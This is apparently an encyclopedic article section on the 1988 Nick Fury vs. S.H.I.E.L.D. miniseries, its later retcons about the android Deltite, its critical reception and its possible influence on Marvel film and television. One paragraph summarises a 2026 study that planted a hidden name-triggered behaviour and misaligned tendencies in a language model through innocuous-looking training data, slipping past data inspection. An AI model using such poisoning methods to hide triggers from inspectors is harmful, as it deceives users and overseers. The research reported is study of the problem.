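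The Deltite's real aims were personal power and immortality. Its failing body makes the wish for immortality easy to understand. The wish for power may be less its own, because part of its mind came from Strucker, a former Hydra leader who wanted to rule the world. Still, nobody had told the Deltite to pursue either aim, and it spent a long time planning for both.

The other Deltites had much less freedom. Their leader had programmed them, and most of them did as it wished. But the leader evidently could not rely on programming alone, since it also gave them a religion and promised them a cure. They killed the leader when they found out that the promise was false.

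The androids had just learned that the Deltite was a liar, but they died still believing its teaching that human beings were too disorderly to live under. Unlike Quartermain's copy, which rebelled against the cause itself, they had rebelled because the Deltite betrayed it.

One could argue that this copy was no freer than the rest, since it had the mind of a loyal S.H.I.E.L.D. agent and did what a loyal agent would do. But it could not have learned from Quartermain's memories how to respond to discovering that it was a machine, because the real Quartermain had never faced such a discovery.

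## Later changes to the story, its reception and its influence

The miniseries ended with S.H.I.E.L.D. closed and several of its best-known agents apparently dead. Marvel's writers reversed most of that over the next six years, and in 1994 they took away the Deltite's independence.

### The 1989 series

*Nick Fury, Agent of S.H.I.E.L.D.*, the ongoing series that began in 1989, opens with the agency still closed. According to Earth's Mightiest Blog's *Nick Fury Agent of SHIELD #1-6 (1989)*, a Hydra subgroup called Death's Head is killing its former agents. The group comes for Dum Dum Dugan but instead kills his wife and an LMD serving as his decoy, the purpose for which S.H.I.E.L.D. had invented LMDs. The members of Death's Head are aliens whom Baron Strucker indoctrinated during the Second World War, and their leader is his descendant, Werner von Strucker.

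Death's Head is finished by #6. In that issue, as Fandom quotes it, Valentina tells Fury that their former agency is finished, but that the world still needs somebody to handle what it left behind. She asks why they can't carry on without making a mess of it this time, and he answers, "Maybe." Comics Review's *S.H.I.E.L.D volume 1* (2017) describes the agency that followed as leaner and cleaner, with a nominal United Nations mandate.

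Atomic Avenue's *Fury of S.H.I.E.L.D.* correctly places the Deltite affair in the 1988 miniseries. People often place it in this series instead, an easy mistake because the two comics share much of their cast. Comics Review misdates the miniseries to 1989, probably because the paperback collection carries that year.

### The missing agents

The ongoing series returned to the Deltites near its end, in a story that ran from #42 to #47 and brought Strucker back from the dead. In the January 1993 issue, the agents everyone thought the Deltites had killed turn out to be alive. According to CLZ's *The Dead Zone*, somebody had kept them in stasis for use in a later plot. One of them, Clay Quartermain, has recovered physically, but his memories are not his own and he works for Hydra.

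A month later, Fury calls in the surviving Howling Commandos because he needs people he can trust. With Captain America's help, he finds the last of the captured agents and knocks them out. According to CLZ's *Skeletons Reborn*, they all believe they have served Hydra loyally from the start. Its cast list includes Jasper Sitwell, Jimmy Woo and Gaffer Levine. Jack Rollins and Eric Koenig are not listed for either issue, so they may not have been among the agents he found.

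Marvel's own history of S.H.I.E.L.D. attributes the brainwashing to Hydra. It places the sleeping agents deep inside S.H.I.E.L.D. Central, the agency's New York base, where nobody had thought to look.

Quartermain's return reverses the end of the miniseries. His android copy, which stayed true to what he believed in in Book Six, was closer to him in character than the man who came back in 1993 with his body but none of his loyalties.

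The rescue also weakens the 1988 story a little. The Deltites meant to kill Kate Neville once they had what they needed from her, and they had no obvious reason to treat their other Originals more gently. Quartermain also had a funeral in Book Two, so either S.H.I.E.L.D. buried an empty coffin or someone dug him up.

The later changes brought back several popular characters, and some were deliberate attempts to fix problems in the miniseries. AIPT's *'S.H.I.E.L.D.: Hydra Reborn' review* describes the Marvel editor Ralph Macchio's foreword to a volume that collects the end of the ongoing series. Macchio wrote that he and the writer Dan Chichester both had logical questions about the miniseries, and that he had Chichester answer them in later comics. The credits don't quite match this account. CLZ names Gregory Wright as the writer of both 1993 issues, and Barry Dutter wrote the 1994 comic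 that answered the largest question. Chichester may have worked out ideas that others scripted, or the reviewer may have mixed up the names.

### The 1994 one-shot

The largest question was where the Deltite came from. Dutter answered it in *Fury*, a single long issue dated May 1994, which M.C. Wyman drew and Macchio edited. Marvel's *FURY (1994) #1* page advertises the "hidden origins" of Fury and S.H.I.E.L.D. According to CLZ, the comic connects the old war stories, the 1960s strip, the 1989 series and the miniseries.

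In Dutter's version, as Marvel Fandom summarises it, the Nazi scientist Arnim Zola built the Deltite and based it on Strucker's mind. Jake Fury, Nick's brother, then smuggled it into S.H.I.E.L.D. to cause havoc later. Atomic Avenue's *Fury (1st Series)* describes the scheme as a "sleeper" plan that Strucker put in place at the fall of the Third Reich. S.H.I.E.L.D. did not exist in 1945, so Strucker can only have laid the groundwork then.

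Jake was well placed to do it. In Marvel's history of the agency, he is a technician at Stark Industries and a double agent for Hydra who also serves Roxxon, which might explain how the Delta files ended up on Roxxon's computer. He destroys the first Helicarrier. Colonel Rick Stoner, S.H.I.E.L.D.'s first director, finds him out, but Hydra kills Stoner before he can tell anyone, and Nick Fury gets the job. (Accounts of Stoner's own appointment differ. Atomic Avenue has Tony Stark choosing him, while in Marvel's history Stark recommends Fury and the council prefers Stoner.)

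The Deltite knew none of this and believed that its actions were its own. Marvel Fandom cites Book Six of the miniseries for that belief and *Fury* #1 for the Deltite's real origin, which nobody had yet written in 1988. Dutter could leave nearly every event of the miniseries as Harras and Neary had shown it. The Deltite still takes over the Executive Board, invents a religion and hunts Fury for the formula. But the takeover, which had looked like an android's revolt against S.H.I.E.L.D., is now a Hydra attack led by an android that doesn't know it is Hydra's weapon.

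The new origin does little to explain the hunt for the Infinity Formula, since an android with a failing body would have wanted it regardless of who built the android. Marvel's history now credits Hydra with the attempt to steal the formula, which makes the theft sound like part of Strucker's plan. It is also odd that a sleeper agent becomes Supreme Hydra and gives orders to the organisation that planted it. Strucker couldn't control the weapon he had made, but it still succeeded in closing S.H.I.E.L.D. by the end of Book Six.

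The change doesn't affect Quartermain's copy, because no one in Hydra would have planned for an android to side with S.H.I.E.L.D. and blow up the other androids.

Dutter treated the 1989 series the same way. According to Fandom, *Fury* #1 turns the aliens of Death's Head into more of Zola's machines, which don't know they are machines. Their campaign becomes a distraction while Hydra and the Red Skull, another Nazi villain, prepare to resurrect Strucker. This change creates its own plot hole, because Fury remembers the wartime destruction of a town called Gruenstadt, which now seems never to have happened.

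Researchers have used training data to plant something a little like a hidden purpose in real AI models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise. They also trained the model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and 15.7% when clean examples were added to the training data. An inspector who tested the suspect data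 by itself could therefore miss the danger, much as S.H.I.E.L.D. missed the Deltite. But these models learned only a response to a particular cue, while the Deltite had a whole man's ambitions from Zola and needed no cue. The experiments also measured only the models' answers, not any beliefs about where their motives came from.

### After 1994

AIPT's reviewer notes that Marvel has since rewritten most of the origin story in *Fury*. Two of the later changes also retroactively affect the story of the miniseries.

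One later change concerns Jake Fury. In *Secret Warriors* #26, according to Marvel Fandom, Leonardo da Vinci created the first LMD. Nick and Jake Fury open Leonardo's tomb in 1961 with a man named Thomas Davidson, and the technology inside makes a robot copy of Jake. The copy later goes insane and becomes the villain Scorpio. CLZ's cast list for the 1994 comic lists Scorpio as Jake Fury's other name. Together, these details suggest that the man who smuggled the Deltite into S.H.I.E.L.D. may have been an android too, although neither source draws that conclusion.

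The other change concerns Dugan and does more damage. According to Marvel Fandom, he is badly injured in 1966. Fury puts his body into suspended animation and has his mind beamed into an LMD, with a replacement ready whenever he loses one. Only Fury knows this, and Dugan thinks the Infinity Formula has kept him young. The change explains why Dugan had aged no faster than Fury without any serum, which Mougin had complained about in 1983.

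But it also means that one of Fury's most loyal friends in the miniseries, presented there as human, was an LMD the whole time. Fury would have known for over twenty years that an LMD could live as one of his agents without anyone noticing, including the agent, so it is hard to see why he took until Book Three to suspect that LMDs were replacing his people.

### What critics made of it

Reviewers mostly like the plot but complain about the wordy dialogue. The Slings and Arrows calls the pacing excellent because Harras reveals an immense conspiracy gradually and cuts between Fury, the people now running his agency and the people controlling them. The same review finds the comic "extremely wordy", with much of the dialogue either unnecessary or there to explain the plot to the reader. By the middle of the series, Neary had learned to leave extra room in his panels for the speech balloons.

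The reviewer thinks Neary's art comes close to Steranko's on some pages, but that on others he draws the minimum the story needs. The reviewer finds Bernie Jaye's pale, washed-out colours strange at first, but thinks they grow on the reader and were ahead of their time.

Earth's Mightiest Blog found the story "a little predictable, but pretty good". Comics Review describes the series as a frantic thriller that puts momentum ahead of common sense and continuity. The reviewer means this as praise, and the description is fair, because the Deltites frame and hunt a man they could have sent for at any time. Macchio's foreword suggests that people inside Marvel had also noticed the gaps, and minded them more than the reviewer did.

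Comics Review compares the story with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace the people of a small town with emotionless duplicates. The comparison fits in that the Deltites also look like friends and despise human emotion. But the reviewer exaggerates in writing that everybody in S.H.I.E.L.D. has been "turned", since most of the people chasing Fury are humans who have received false orders. That part of the story is closer to *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, the reviewer's other comparison, in which the hero's own service deceives him.

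The Slings and Arrows claims that Harras and Neary were "there first" with a plot that comics and films have reused ever since. That may be true of superhero comics, but it isn't true of spy stories generally. In *Three Days of the Condor* (1975), a CIA employee goes on the run from his own agency.

Matthew Costello discusses the series in *Secret Identity Crisis* (2009), a book about comic books and Cold War America. Comics Review's 2017 reviewer also puts it in a political context, arguing that stories about "our side's" spies became harder to enjoy as one covert agency after another turned out to be manipulative and out of control. On this reading, Harras drew on a distrust his readers already felt. But the androids soften the criticism, since they let S.H.I.E.L.D. commit terrible crimes without making its human agents the criminals.

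### *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*

In the 2014 film *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*, Hydra has been inside S.H.I.E.L.D. since the agency's early days. Its agents there are human, so the betrayal can't be blamed on androids, and Captain America has to destroy S.H.I.E.L.D. to stop them. Fury goes into hiding after his own colleagues try to kill him.

Earth's Mightiest Blog states that the film used several elements of the miniseries. Almost a year before the film's release, the fan writer MarkJulian (2013) had made the case in more detail in *CAPTAIN AMERICA*, a post on ComicBookMovie.com. The post pointed out that two characters in the film, Alexander Pierce and Jack Rollins, first appeared in Harras's comic. Fury was also on the run in both stories. The post wrongly predicted that the Winter Soldier, Captain America's old friend Bucky, would turn out to be an android who believed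 he was Bucky. It also named Zola as the Deltite's creator in the 1988 story, but Dutter added that detail six years after the miniseries.

The shared names are the best evidence that the film borrowed from the comic. They show that someone at Marvel Studios had at least looked through a list of S.H.I.E.L.D. agents. But the filmmakers took only Pierce's name, not his character. In the film he leads Hydra's infiltrators, while in the comic he is one of the few people Fury can trust.

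The makers of *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* give a different account of where its plot came from. According to /Film's *How Was The 'Captain America: The Winter Soldier' Ending Conceived?*, Marvel Studios president Kevin Feige had the idea while working out timelines for the first Captain America film. He thought the United States would have recruited Hydra's scientists after the war, and he wondered what would follow if Hydra had kept growing inside S.H.I.E.L.D. In Uproxx's *Marvel's Kevin Feige discusses the big reveals of 'Captain America: The Winter Soldier'*, he compares Hydra's scientists to Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer who later worked for the United States. When the interviewer brought up *Secret Warriors*, Feige agreed at once and also mentioned Steranko and Scorpio.

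ScreenCrush's *The Comic That Secretly Influences 'Captain America 2'* also argues that *Secret Warriors* influenced the film. In that comic's first issue, Fury hacks into a computer and learns that Hydra has always controlled S.H.I.E.L.D. This is much closer to the film's twist than the 1988 story is, in which one android controls both organisations for its own ends.

In Den of Geek's *Captain America 2*, screenwriter Stephen McFeely recalls that Feige brought the idea of S.H.I.E.L.D.'s fall to him and his co-writer, Christopher Markus. Asked about comics in /Film's *On Set Interview*, Markus remembered Captain America stories of the 1970s and 1980s in which the hero kept throwing down his costume to go and search for America. The two writers named films as influences on the conspiracy, above all *Three Days of the Condor*. Markus mentioned the Infinity Formula only in a joke about a world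 in which everyone is a hundred years old. The Deltite is a single evil genius, the kind of villain Markus told Fandango would have diminished the film's conspiracy, because the writers wanted the whole society to be corrupt.

The directors were unlikely to want androids either. Anthony Russo explains in Plumb's *Joe And Anthony Russo Share 15 Captain America: The Winter Soldier Secrets* that they removed as much science fiction as they could, although they kept Zola as a mind inside a computer.

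None of these people mentions the miniseries. They may still have read it, and Feige's remark about putting Fury on the run would fit Harras's comic as well as *Secret Warriors*. But the only evidence of influence is the resemblance that critics have noticed. If the film closely resembles any version of the Deltite story, it is the 1994 version, which involves Zola and a Nazi plan that continued after the war.

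### *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.*

The television series *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.* came much closer to the 1988 plot in its fourth season (2016–17). The scientist Holden Radcliffe builds an LMD called Aida, who kidnaps Agent Melinda May and replaces her with a copy. None of May's colleagues notices. This gave viewers reason to doubt everyone else, according to Nerdist's interview with the show's producers. Screen Rant's *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D. LMD Storyline Concludes Next Week* reports that copies of team leader Phil Coulson and three others follow.

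May's copy at first believes it is May. In the episode "Self Control", it lets the surviving humans escape and then blows up the base with itself and Coulson's copy inside. Quartermain's copy does nearly the same in Book Six. The captured agents live in a simulated world where Hydra rules and May serves it, much as the real Sitwell and Woo woke in 1993 believing they had always belonged to Hydra.

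These are closer parallels than anything in the film, but the producers did not trace them to Harras. In TVLine's *S.H.I.E.L.D. EPs On Finally Playing With LMDs, The Emotional Fallout To Come* (2016), Jed Whedon explained only that LMDs were something the team had long wanted to get to. His fellow producer Jeffrey Bell joked that they cost less than setting a man's head on fire with computer graphics, as the show had been doing with the character Ghost Rider. Marvel's website published a guide to LMD comics that December, *Life Model Decoys* (2016), for viewers who wanted to read more. It recommends issues from eleven different series and leaves out *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D.*
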